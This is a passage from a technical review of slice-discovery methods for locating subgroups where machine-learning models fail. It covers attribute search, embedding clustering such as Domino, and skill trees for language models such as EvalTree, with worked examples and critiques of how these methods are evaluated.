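Here e_S is the average error in the slice, e is the average error overall and n is the number of cases in the dataset. The weight α is unrelated to alpha-investing. The first part grows with the slice's error, and the second subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller slices. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine reports the slices with the highest scores above 0. By default, a slice must also contain at least 32 cases and at least 1% of the dataset.

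The choice of α determines which slices can score above zero. When α is 0.5, none can, because a slice with a share p of the cases has at most 1/p times the average error. Sagadeeva and Boehm use 0.95 in most of their experiments. Even at that setting, men are the only group in the census table above with a positive score, 0.14. The score for people with doctorates gains 0.57 from their high loss but loses 3.7 because the group is so small. They would appear in the results only with an α above 0.992.

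In return, SliceLine can guarantee that it has found the highest-scoring slices without checking them all. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove cases, so a narrower slice never has more cases or more errors than the wider one. That puts a limit on its score. Suppose that a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 road images, that α is 0.95, and that the engineer wants only the single worst slice:

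| Slice | Images | Errors | Score | Highest score a narrower slice could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 200 | 40 | 0.75 | 7.35 |
| motorway | 300 | 45 | 0.36 | 7.49 |
| rain | 120 | 9 | −0.60 | 0.21 |
| tunnel | 25 | 10 | none (support below 32) | none |

The best case for a slice within "rain" is that it keeps all nine errors and shrinks to the minimum of 32 images. Its error rate would be 28%, and its score would be

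0.95 × (0.28/0.10 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000/32 − 1) ≈ 0.21

"Night" already scores 0.75, so SliceLine can skip every combination that includes "rain" without looking at the images. It also skips every combination that includes "tunnel", because those slices are too small. It still has to check "night and motorway". If that slice had 60 images and 24 errors, it would score 2.07 and become the new best, which would let SliceLine skip even more combinations.

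Skipping works well on real data. On the census data, SliceLine took at most 68 seconds at any setting, while Slice Finder had needed more than 100. Sagadeeva and Boehm also ran SliceLine on a day of advertising data with 192 million rows and about 76 million yes-or-no columns. Only 209 columns had enough support, and a search of up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a small cluster. For three other datasets, they had to stop at three or four conditions. In two of these, many attributes were so closely related that adding conditions barely shrank the slices.

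The minimum support that makes this possible also excludes rare slices. In the advertising data, 1% is 1.9 million rows. The feature in Apple's advertisement accounts for 0.1% of queries, so SliceLine's default settings would exclude it even if it failed every time.

SliceLine has lasted better than Slice Finder. Apache SystemDS, an open-source machine-learning system, includes SliceLine, while Debelak could find no current software for Slice Finder. But SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that requiring a minimum slice size and having a person check the few slices reported make false discoveries unlikely. That seems optimistic. On two language-model benchmarks, SliceLine reported groups with high error rates, but Repantis and colleagues could confirm none of the properties they tested.

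### AutoSlicer

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) describes a Google system that spreads the search over many computers and uses significance tests again. It also handles measures such as F1, which Slice Finder and SliceLine can't use because they aren't averages over individual cases. To test a slice, AutoSlicer draws 20 random resamples of the dataset, in which some cases appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the difference between the slice and the whole dataset in each. The slice counts as significant if the difference is large compared with how much it varies between resamples.

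AutoSlicer, like Slice Finder, starts with single conditions, but it then adds conditions to the slices closest to being significant before it tries the others. On a sample of the census data, this prioritised search found 374 weak slices in 50,800 seconds of computing time, while checking every combination found 303 in 412,000 seconds. The counts differ partly because the resampling is random and partly because AutoSlicer drops slices contained in other significant ones. On two larger datasets, about traffic stops and safe driving, only the prioritised search finished within eight hours.

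Many of those 374 slices could be false alarms. AutoSlicer tested 30,308 slices and counted any with a p-value below 0.01, without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if the model had no weak slices, testing that many at the 1% level could flag about 300 by chance. The sample also had only 3,918 people, and the experiment allowed slices with a single member. The computing results are useful, but the number of slices found isn't good evidence that the search finds real weaknesses.

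### Attributes for images

Photographs don't come with labels for attributes such as weather or clothing, so in 2025 two teams used other models to add those labels and then ran the same kind of search.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from a list of attributes that matter for safety. For pedestrians, these include age, clothing colour and whether something blocks the view. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, assigns each image a value for most of these attributes, and SliceLine searches the resulting table. The team tested this method on three models for driving and railway scenes. For a pedestrian detector trained on American street scenes, the worst of the top five slices held 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%,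 compared with about 6% overall. The weak slices for that detector and for a second model, which labels street scenes pixel by pixel, often involved blocked views, skin colour and clothing colour. The team had first removed pedestrians who took up very few pixels, because size would otherwise have dominated the results.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) has GPT choose the attributes as well. It shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ, and also asks which properties might cause confusion between similar categories. GPT then tags every image with a value for each attribute, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The search skips any slice with fewer than ten images, along with all narrower slices within it, which made it 510 times faster than listing all combinations of four attributes. It found that one image classifier tended to label white teddy bears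 as polar bears when the teddy bears weren't holding anything.

Supporters of attribute search promise short, clear descriptions like that one. But it was one of 1,086 weak slices for that classifier, and a small model for detecting body poses had 11,357. That is too many to read, so an engineer depends on the ranking.

### When the labels are wrong

Models make mistakes when they fill in the columns. Chen, Zhao and Xu say these rarely matter, because a few wrongly tagged images don't change a slice's average. Gannamaneni and colleagues found much larger effects. They tested an image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, for which human annotators had already recorded attributes such as hats and beards. The classifier should have answered "person" every time, but it often answered "artifact" when someone wore a hat. They ran the search with CLIP's labels and with the human ones:

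| Slice | Error rate, CLIP's labels | Error rate after correction | Error rate, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

CLIP's labels roughly halved the error rate for women in hats. They also put a false slice, people with hats and pale skin, at the top of the list because CLIP is poor at identifying pale skin.

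Both teams can be right, because the harm depends on how rare the slice is. According to the human annotators, 2,947 of the photographs show women in hats. CLIP put 7,393 in that slice, so at least 60% of those were wrong. Those mistakes are only about 2% of the photographs outside the slice. If a labelling model wrongly includes 2% of the images outside a slice, it does little harm when the slice holds half the data, but the wrong images can outnumber the correct ones when it holds 1.5%. In a slice of ten images, the minimum in *HiBug2*, one wrong tag can move the error rate by ten points.

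The correction in the third column needs only a rough idea of how often the labels are right. Let P be the share of images labelled "hat" that really show one, and Q the share labelled "no hat" that really don't. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with CLIP's, the error rate for each label is a weighted average of the true rates with and without hats, as it was for SemSlicer's slices. That gives one equation for each label, and solving the two together gives

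true rate with hats = [Q × (rate with "hat" label) − (1 − P) × (rate with "no hat" label)] / (P + Q − 1)

For example, suppose P is 60%, Q is 95%, and the error rates are 32% for images labelled "hat" and 7.25% for the rest. The true error rate for images with hats is then (0.95 × 32% − 0.4 × 7.25%) / 0.55, or 50%. If P and Q add up to 1, hats are equally common under both labels, so the labels carry no information and no correction is possible. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices where the sum is close to 1, including the one for pale skin.

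Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate P and Q from 60 images per attribute. The pedestrian images had no labels to compare with, so people checked those 60 by hand, which is much less work than labelling everything. But the corrected rates in the table differ from the true ones by 4 to 18 points, and they wrongly rank hats without beards above women in hats. The researchers found that the classifier's mistakes weren't always independent of CLIP's, which may explain part of the error. They argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding what to inspect next, but not for reporting how often a product fails.

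### Attributes that nobody recorded

A search can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from the table. *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives this as the main drawback of the early methods, which work only if someone has chosen the right categories and the data contains them. With machine-made attributes, the data no longer has to contain the categories beforehand, because a model can add a column to any set of images. *HiBug2* also relies less on engineers to choose the categories, because GPT can suggest attributes they didn't think of.

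Searching the test images also cannot reveal that a model misses pedestrians lying down in the snow if no image shows one. *HiBug2* therefore predicts weak slices beyond the test set, either by replacing one tag of a known weak slice with the most similar alternative or by asking GPT for combinations of tags that are likely to cause errors. On all three tasks, the model performed worse on the predicted slices than it did overall, by 8% to 65%.

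*FailureAtlas* (2025) tests text-to-image models, so it can generate the cases it needs instead of taking them from a recorded dataset. It starts with an object, adds attributes one at a time from a list of 437, and has the model generate several images of each combination. Another model checks whether the images match the prompt, and combinations that fail too often count as weak slices. The search can reach combinations that no existing dataset contains, as long as the attributes are on the list.

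A person or a model still has to write the list of attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete and that methods without a fixed list could find more novel weaknesses. Having GPT write the list makes it longer, but a property that neither GPT nor the engineers include still won't be recorded. Attribute search is therefore much better at finding unexpected combinations of familiar properties than at finding an unfamiliar property.

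## The case for finding slices in learned representations

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the X-rays that a model had got wrong. The model was supposed to spot collapsed lungs, and many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The dataset records 14 conditions for its 112,120 X-rays but not whether there is a drain, so no search of the recorded attributes could have found this. Datasets of images, audio and text often lack the relevant attribute, so some researchers search the numbers that a neural network computes from each case.

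### Hidden subclasses

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reported the missing drains. They call the general problem *hidden stratification*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. They compared subclasses on three tasks, using a radiologist's labels:

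| Task | All cases | A subclass where the model does well | A subclass where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a drain) | 0.77 (without a drain) |
| Abnormal bones or joints (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative disease) |
| Hip fracture (share detected) | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced) | 90.0% (subtle) |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it, so guessing gets 0.5. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and these dominate the overall score. They are also the least urgent, because a drain means doctors have already found and treated the problem, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

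Labelling subclasses and reading through errors both take a lot of a radiologist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They used the numbers the model had computed for each test case to group similar cases into clusters, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For bones and joints, the two clusters had nearly the same mix of subclasses, so the method would have revealed nothing.

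### Embeddings and the first methods

An *embedding* is the list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network computes from a case. The numbers work like coordinates, so cases that the network treats as similar lie close together. Nobody decides what each number means, and photographs taken at night may end up near each other even though no one has labelled them that way. Methods that search embeddings assume that if a model fails on many cases in one region, those failures share a reason.

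*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that trains an ordinary model, compresses its embeddings to a few dimensions, and clusters them. It clusters each class separately because a hidden subclass lies inside a class. Standard clustering tended to absorb small groups into larger ones, and these small groups were often the rare subclasses on which the model did badly, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than usual. The clusters can then serve as groups for retraining the model.

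*The Spotlight* (2021) moves a round region through the embedding space to make the average loss inside it as high as possible. A minimum size keeps the region from shrinking to a handful of high-loss cases. The method needs no recorded attributes and works with many kinds of model. But loss doesn't distinguish a false alarm from a miss, so one region can contain both.

### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino, a three-step method for finding groups of cases that look alike and that a model gets wrong in the same way.

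1. **Embed.** Domino usually takes its embeddings from a separate network instead of the model under test. For photographs this is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts and gives a picture and a matching phrase similar embeddings.
2. **Slice.** Domino fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a mix of correct outputs and a mix of model outputs.
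3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Subtracting the average for "car", for example, leaves whatever distinguishes these cars from others.

The second step needs a closer look. For a case with embedding z, correct output y and model output ŷ, cluster j gets the weight

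weightⱼ = shareⱼ × fitⱼ(z) × [Pⱼ(y) × Pⱼ(ŷ)]^γ

Here shareⱼ is the cluster's share of all cases, fitⱼ(z) measures how well the embedding fits the cluster, and the two probabilities come from the cluster's mixes of outputs. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that the case belongs to that cluster. Domino alternates between assigning cases to clusters in this way and recalculating each cluster from its members.

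The exponent γ determines how much the outputs count. Suppose that two clusters of equal size contain only cars. Cluster A shows cars from the outside, and the model recognises 90% of them. Cluster B shows car interiors, and the model recognises 30%. The model has missed a car whose embedding fits A 20 times better than B. The probabilities are then:

| γ | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
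| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. With CLIP, the fit is a product of 128 numbers, one for each dimension that Domino keeps, and can favour a cluster by far more than 20 to 1, so 10 is less extreme than it looks in this example. Appending each case's loss to its embedding and then running ordinary clustering often fails for a similar reason, since one extra number has little influence among so many. Raising γ produces slices with more errors, but their members look less alike.

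The result also depends on where the clusters start. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from groups of similar embeddings, they got slices that mixed different outcomes, such as false alarms and correct detections. Domino starts each cluster almost entirely inside one cell of the confusion matrix. With 25 clusters and a yes-or-no task, each of the four cells gets at least six. Once the clusters settle, Domino reports the clusters whose mix of model outputs differs most from their mix of correct outputs. A cluster with equal numbers of false alarms and misses would show no difference and go unreported, but starting from single cells makes such clusters unlikely.

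A Domino slice is therefore both an input slice and an output slice. It is defined partly by what the picture shows and partly by the correct output and the model's output. Eyuboglu and colleagues' formal definition omits the model's output, but their published code includes it.

Such a slice, like a cell of the confusion matrix, can't be used to measure an error rate. To learn how often the model misses car interiors, an engineer has to collect all the examples of them, including those the model recognised.

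The car example comes from *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, in which Eyuboglu and colleagues test a standard image classifier on 50,000 photographs. The classifier made 155 mistakes about whether a photograph showed a car. Domino found a slice of 15 images, mostly of cars the classifier had missed. Its descriptions of the slice suggested car interiors, and inspecting the images confirmed this. Other slices showed racing cars, police vehicles and cars off road. One slice had no visible theme, and several of the 155 "mistakes" were cars that the dataset had labelled as something else.

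### Testing Domino on planted slices

Examples like these can't show how many weak slices a method misses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created weak slices on purpose. In one case, they selected photographs of celebrities so that people with glasses usually wore neckties and people without glasses usually didn't. A model trained on these photographs to detect neckties correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of those who also wore glasses. The researchers then checked whether Domino could find the slice of people with glasses but no necktie without being told about glasses.

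They repeated this in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity:

| Kind of slice | How they planted it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | a property usually accompanies the correct output, but not in this slice | 706 |
| Noisy labels | up to 30% of a subclass has wrong labels | 327 |
| Rare | a subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |

A setting counted only if the model's accuracy was at least ten points lower on the planted slice. The main score, *precision-at-10*, is the fraction of a discovered slice's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice. If a method returns several slices, the best match counts.

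Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it also ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice.

Embeddings from the model under test, which GEORGE and Spotlight had used, scored nearly 15 points lower on photographs than those from a separate network. It is less clear whether learning from text helps. CLIP, which learns from both images and text, beat a network trained only on images by nine points when Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated a model's predictions, but the two did equally well on photographs when the predictions came from models the team had trained.

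With the same embeddings for every method, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, about twice GEORGE's score. On correlation slices, sorting the cases into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino. For example, if nearly everyone the model wrongly labels as wearing a necktie wears glasses, the false positives already form the slice. Correlation slices made up more than half of the settings, so it makes sense to check the confusion matrix before trying more complicated methods.

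### Measuring whether a slice hangs together

Planted slices come with labels that reveal whether a method has found them, but natural ones don't. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a way to measure *coherence*, how much a slice's members have in common, without such labels. It links every case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and counts how many of these links stay inside the slice:

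compactness = (links from one member to another) / (number of members)

If every case has ten links and an average of seven lead to other members of the group, the compactness is 7. In photographs of celebrities, narrower groups, such as blond men, were always more compact than the wider groups that contained them, as they should be. The variance of the embeddings, a more obvious measure, sometimes gave the opposite ranking.

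The accompanying method, MCSD, chooses a set of cases that has both high loss and many internal links. On a public set of 886 planted slices, its precision-at-10 was higher than Domino's for every kind:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

MCSD also scored highest on compactness, but that is weaker evidence because compactness is what it maximises. These precision scores provide an independent check.

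The method needs only a loss for each case, so it isn't limited to classification. In driving scenes, it found a group of night photographs on which a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8, compared with 71.4 overall. A sample of the photographs with the highest losses showed no such pattern. Among chest X-rays of healthy patients, it found a slice of images taken from the left side. The model classified 63% of that slice correctly, compared with 91% for healthy patients overall.

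### Clustering by concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the tested model reached its answer. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) consider such explanations unreliable. Their method works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then bases its final answer on those predictions alone. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to find which concepts most influence the wrong answers. It then clusters only the cases the model got wrong, using the model's scores for those concepts. It explains each cluster by naming the concepts that most strongly determine which cases belong to it.

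Konforti and colleagues compared precision-at-10 on four datasets with known weak slices. These are the results for models that learned the concepts first and the final answer afterwards:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Celebrities | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
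| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE because its concepts include the properties that define the weak slices, such as the background behind a bird, hair colour, and whether a pair of digits is red. Someone had to label those properties for training, so the results don't show that CB-SLICE can find a property nobody labelled. Its explanations can still help an engineer decide what kind of examples to add. In one slice from the digit task, for example, the model kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2.

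### Many cases in one image

A detector may miss one of 30 objects in a street photograph. An embedding of the whole photograph mostly represents the other 29 objects and the background. *GH-ESD*, from a team at Apple, therefore treats each object or mistaken detection as a separate case.

GH-ESD uses a language model to propose causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", instead of clustering embeddings. The language model draws on general knowledge and descriptions of images from the dataset. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each proposal. GH-ESD keeps a proposal if errors become more common as the fit improves. It looks for this trend in small windows of cases and takes the steepest slope. Noise could easily produce such a slope, but a stricter test based on rank correlation gave almost the same results.

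To test GH-ESD on real failures, three researchers studied the mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 patterns, half of them for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching cases to the patterns. On the detection patterns, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for a clustering method that marked a whole image as wrong if any object in it was wrong. Proposals based on general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those based on the dataset alone scored 0.21. Most of the success therefore came from guessing in advance where detectors fail, which is closer to how an engineer writes slices by hand than to clustering.

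### Do neighbours fail for the same reason?

A network's embedding reflects the properties it learned to use. The model for collapsed lungs relied on drains, so its embeddings separated patients with drains from those without. Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise found that a model's own embeddings did relatively well on correlation slices, where the model uses a misleading property. But a model can also fail because it never learned to detect a property, and then its embedding may not contain that property. Using CLIP's embeddings instead helps if people tend to mention the property when they describe pictures, which is likely for glasses and unlikely for the noise pattern of an X-ray machine.

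In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that embeddings can hide such causes, because training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't affect the diagnosis. They instead cluster X-rays by how much of the signal is coarse structure and how much is fine detail. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups matched for size and share of sick patients, in some cases almost twice as much.

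For fluid around the lungs, the worst slice Halimi and colleagues found had an AUC of 0.645, while every slice by age, sex or camera position was above 0.82. However, that figure matches the score of a leftover group that combines all the clusters with fewer than ten images. The images in this group all have unusual signals, but those signals may differ from one another. The researchers also didn't run Domino or a similar method on these images, so they haven't shown that embeddings would miss the problem.

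Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, made a more direct comparison. For each of three medical datasets, they identified the recorded property most closely tied to a model's failures, such as the patient's age or the location of a skin lesion. They then measured how well clusters based only on the images matched that property, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The scores were 0.08 for retinal photographs, 0.12 for skin and 0.11 for chest X-rays. But performance differed by 39 points across the retinal clusters, compared with 5 across the recorded groups. These clusters may have captured a real weakness that no recorded property describes, or some may have been small enough to look bad by chance. Either way, a doctor couldn't tell from the clusters what had gone wrong.

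Cases that share an obvious property can fail for different reasons. In the bird dataset, most landbirds appear on land, so researchers treat landbirds on water as a known weak slice. Konforti and colleagues found that their model still classified about 80% of them correctly. Water alone doesn't explain the errors in one group of misclassified landbirds, where the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

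### From planted slices to natural ones

Planting slices lets researchers count what a method misses and compare methods on the same problem. But they plant slices using recorded attributes or subclasses, so an attribute search could find the same slices if it had those columns. Success on planted slices therefore only indirectly supports the main argument for embeddings, which is that they can reveal properties nobody recorded. Most of the planted properties also have everyday names, such as "eyeglasses", which suits an embedding learned from captions. The planted slices also have large performance gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that weaker planted slices were harder to discover, and naturally occurring ones may be weaker still.

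A trained model also has weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those instead gets no credit. Simulated predictions avoid this by scattering all other errors at random, which makes the planted slice easier to find than it would be in a real model. The Apple team's benchmark uses natural failures but has a similar limitation, because it replaces every error outside its 42 patterns with the correct answer. When CB-SLICE found slices that matched no known group, Konforti and colleagues could only look at the images and judge whether the explanation made sense.

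The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On the bird dataset, *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues, who used different models and made their own validation set, report between 0.53 and 0.72. Precision-at-10 also covers only the ten strongest members of a slice. In the test where Domino scored 0.72 on birds, only 17% of the images in the full matching slices belonged to the known weak groups. An engineer who looked at the top ten images would probably have identified the problem, but using the whole slice to choose training data would have yielded mostly the wrong cases.

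A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. *The Spotlight* warns that its method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that there are none. Domino missed more than 60% of the slices in its own tests, even though each had an accuracy gap of at least ten points.

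## The case for slicing language models by capability

EvalTree showed that GPT-4o mini was 26 percentage points less accurate at trigonometry than at counting arrangements on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. A developer can act on that difference, for instance by collecting trigonometry problems. Supporters of slicing by capability want similar results for everything a language model does. People can ask a language model anything, so nobody has a complete table of attributes to search, and two questions on one topic can require very different abilities. Supporters therefore think a useful slice groups cases that require a particular skill and is described in words.

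*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what a question is about from the skills needed to answer it. Photographs of white foxes share a subject, whereas counting is a skill that questions about foxes, coins or the bars on a chart can all require.

The skill a question requires often becomes clear only when someone solves it, so it may not show up in an embedding of the question. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by searching for questions that need a given skill. Searching by skill labels was 18 to 51 percentage points more precise than searching by image or text embeddings or by subject labels. GPT-4o both wrote the skill labels and judged the search results, which may have favored the skill labels, but the gap is large.

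### The first skill lists

Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) argued in *QualEval* that a single score leaves scientists to work out by hand what to improve. QualEval summarises a benchmark as a short list of skills. In the version Zeng and colleagues later built for a comparison, a language model reads 20 questions at a time, lists the skills they need, and merges all the lists into 20 skills. The model then rates how relevant each skill is to each question, and an optimisation program assigns every question to two skills.

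Moayeri and colleagues produce a much longer list. For each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them about images, GPT-4o writes a step-by-step solution and names the skill that each step uses. It gives every skill several labels, from broad to narrow. One step in a music question has the labels "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". The average question gets 15 labels, and 278 skills have a slice of at least 100 questions.

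These slices revealed differences between three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) whose overall accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Sending each question to the model with the best record on the skills it required raised accuracy by about 3%. Each model's record excluded the question being assigned, so the differences carry over to new questions.

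When a question is labeled with several skills, a wrong answer counts against all of them, including the ones the model has mastered. Suppose a model reads charts perfectly but gets arithmetic wrong half the time, and 60% of chart questions also need arithmetic. Its accuracy on chart questions will be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%, even though all of its errors come from arithmetic.

To test skills separately, Moayeri and colleagues turn single steps of a solution into questions, such as "What are the notes?", and ask each one five times. A model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. Across 60 skills, models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.675). But this test misses a model that gives the same wrong answer five times.

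### EvalTree

A list with only one level of detail can be too broad to locate some weaknesses and too narrow to make sense of others. Zeng and colleagues therefore arrange the skills in a *capability tree*. Each node of the tree stands for a skill and holds the test questions that need it. The top node holds the whole benchmark, and the nodes below it, its children, divide those questions into narrower skills. EvalTree builds and searches the tree in six steps:

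1. **Annotate.** GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill, leaving out the details of the question.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model processes the phrase instead of the question, so questions that need similar skills end up close together.
3. **Cluster.** A standard clustering method divides the questions into two to ten groups, using whichever number separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, and continues down to single questions.
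4. **Describe.** Working upwards from the bottom, GPT-4o mini summarises the children's skills to describe each parent.
5. **Test.** For each node, a *binomial test* gives the probability of getting so few questions right if the model's true accuracy were equal to a threshold that the user chooses. The node counts as weak if this probability is below 5%.
6. **Extract.** Starting at the top, EvalTree reports a node if it is weak and all its children with at least 20 questions are weak too. Otherwise, it moves down to the children. It never reports a node with fewer than five questions.

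Here is an invented tree with five nodes above the single questions, and a threshold of 60%:

| Skill | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Chance of a score this low if the true accuracy were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (top node) | 300 | 195 | 65% | 97% |
| Counting (child of mathematics) | 180 | 135 | 75% | over 99% |
| Geometry (child of mathematics) | 120 | 60 | 50% | 2% |
| Areas (child of geometry) | 60 | 39 | 65% | 82% |
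| Trigonometry (child of geometry) | 60 | 21 | 35% | under 0.1% |

The model isn't weak in mathematics as a whole, so EvalTree moves down to narrower capabilities. The model isn't weak in counting either. It is weak in geometry, but EvalTree doesn't report geometry because the model isn't weak in one of its children, areas. EvalTree moves down again and reports trigonometry, which the model is weak in and which has only single questions below it.

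The rule about children prevents EvalTree from reporting all of geometry when only trigonometry is weak. But it can also hide a broad weakness if the children contain few questions. Suppose the model had got only 30 of the 60 area questions right, so that it scored below 60% on both kinds of geometry. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low on areas 7% of the time, so areas wouldn't count as weak, and EvalTree would again report only trigonometry.

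### EvalTree against its rivals

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and TextDiff on results from MATH and from WildChat, a collection of requests that people had sent to a chatbot. TextDiff prompts GPT-4o with 50 questions that a model got right and 50 that it got wrong to propose 20 possible weaknesses, then keeps those with the lowest accuracy. Performance on held-out cases was consistently lowest for the skills that EvalTree had reported.

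They also simulated a model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. It had a 70% chance of getting an ordinary question right, 14% if the question needed one of the weak skills, and 2.8% if it needed two. Each method reported ten weaknesses:

| Method | Precision: how much of what it reported was really weak | Recall: how much of the real weakness it reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QualEval | 35% | 99.8% | 0.52 |
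| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 0.64 |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 0.75 |

QualEval's skills are so broad that they cover nearly every weak question and many others. One planted weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree named those formulas, while the closest skill on QualEval's list covered linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. GPT-4o mini decided which questions belonged to each planted weakness and had also labelled the skills for EvalTree, so the test wouldn't reveal mistakes that GPT-4o mini makes consistently.

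EvalTree is also cheaper. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and about eight times as much with QualEval. EvalTree calls a language model once for each question and once for each group of questions in its tree, however many weaknesses the user wants. The other two methods compare every question with every skill on their lists.

### From questions to grading criteria

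EvalTree assigns each question one skill and each answer one grade. A long answer to a legal question can be good in some ways and bad in others, and a single grade doesn't show which. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the criteria that experts write for grading such answers. One criterion might be that a legal answer cites the controlling statute, and another that a financial answer finds the right line of a cash-flow statement before calculating a ratio.

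In CRAFT, each case is a question paired with one criterion, so the same answer can succeed in one slice and fail in another. For example, an answer about tax could cite the statute but fail to apply an exception to it. The data has 1,161 questions about law and finance with 20,443 criteria, so each answer produces about 18 results on average. CRAFT's slices are output slices because the criteria are part of the correct output, y.

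A language model describes the skill that each criterion tests, and CRAFT arranges these skills in a tree with six levels. The top two levels use categories supplied with the data. The first separates law from finance, and the second uses narrower categories of criteria. Below these two levels, clustering produces the finest groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro names the groups, proposes a smaller set of broader skills and assigns each group to one of them. It repeats this until only a few skills remain.

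Another language model grades the answers, and each node's score is the share of its criteria that the model under test satisfies. CRAFT considers only nodes with more than 30 criteria and doesn't use a significance test. Thirty-one criteria can be weaker evidence than 31 separate questions, because several may apply to the same answer. A model that misunderstands one question might fail every criterion for that question.

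### Choosing the level of detail

CRAFT searches the tree from the top for nodes whose pass rate is below a threshold. The threshold starts very low, and if CRAFT doesn't find enough nodes, it raises the threshold and searches again, whereas EvalTree uses one fixed threshold. Once CRAFT has chosen a node, it rules out everything above and below that node, so the chosen skills don't overlap.

Smaller increases in the threshold tend to produce narrower skills, because a parent's pass rate is an average of its children's, so at least one child has a pass rate no higher than the parent's. In the invented tree, if the threshold rises from 30% to 40%, CRAFT chooses trigonometry, which has a pass rate of 35%, and rules out geometry. If the threshold rises from 30% to 55%, the search reaches geometry first, with a pass rate of 50%, and chooses it instead.

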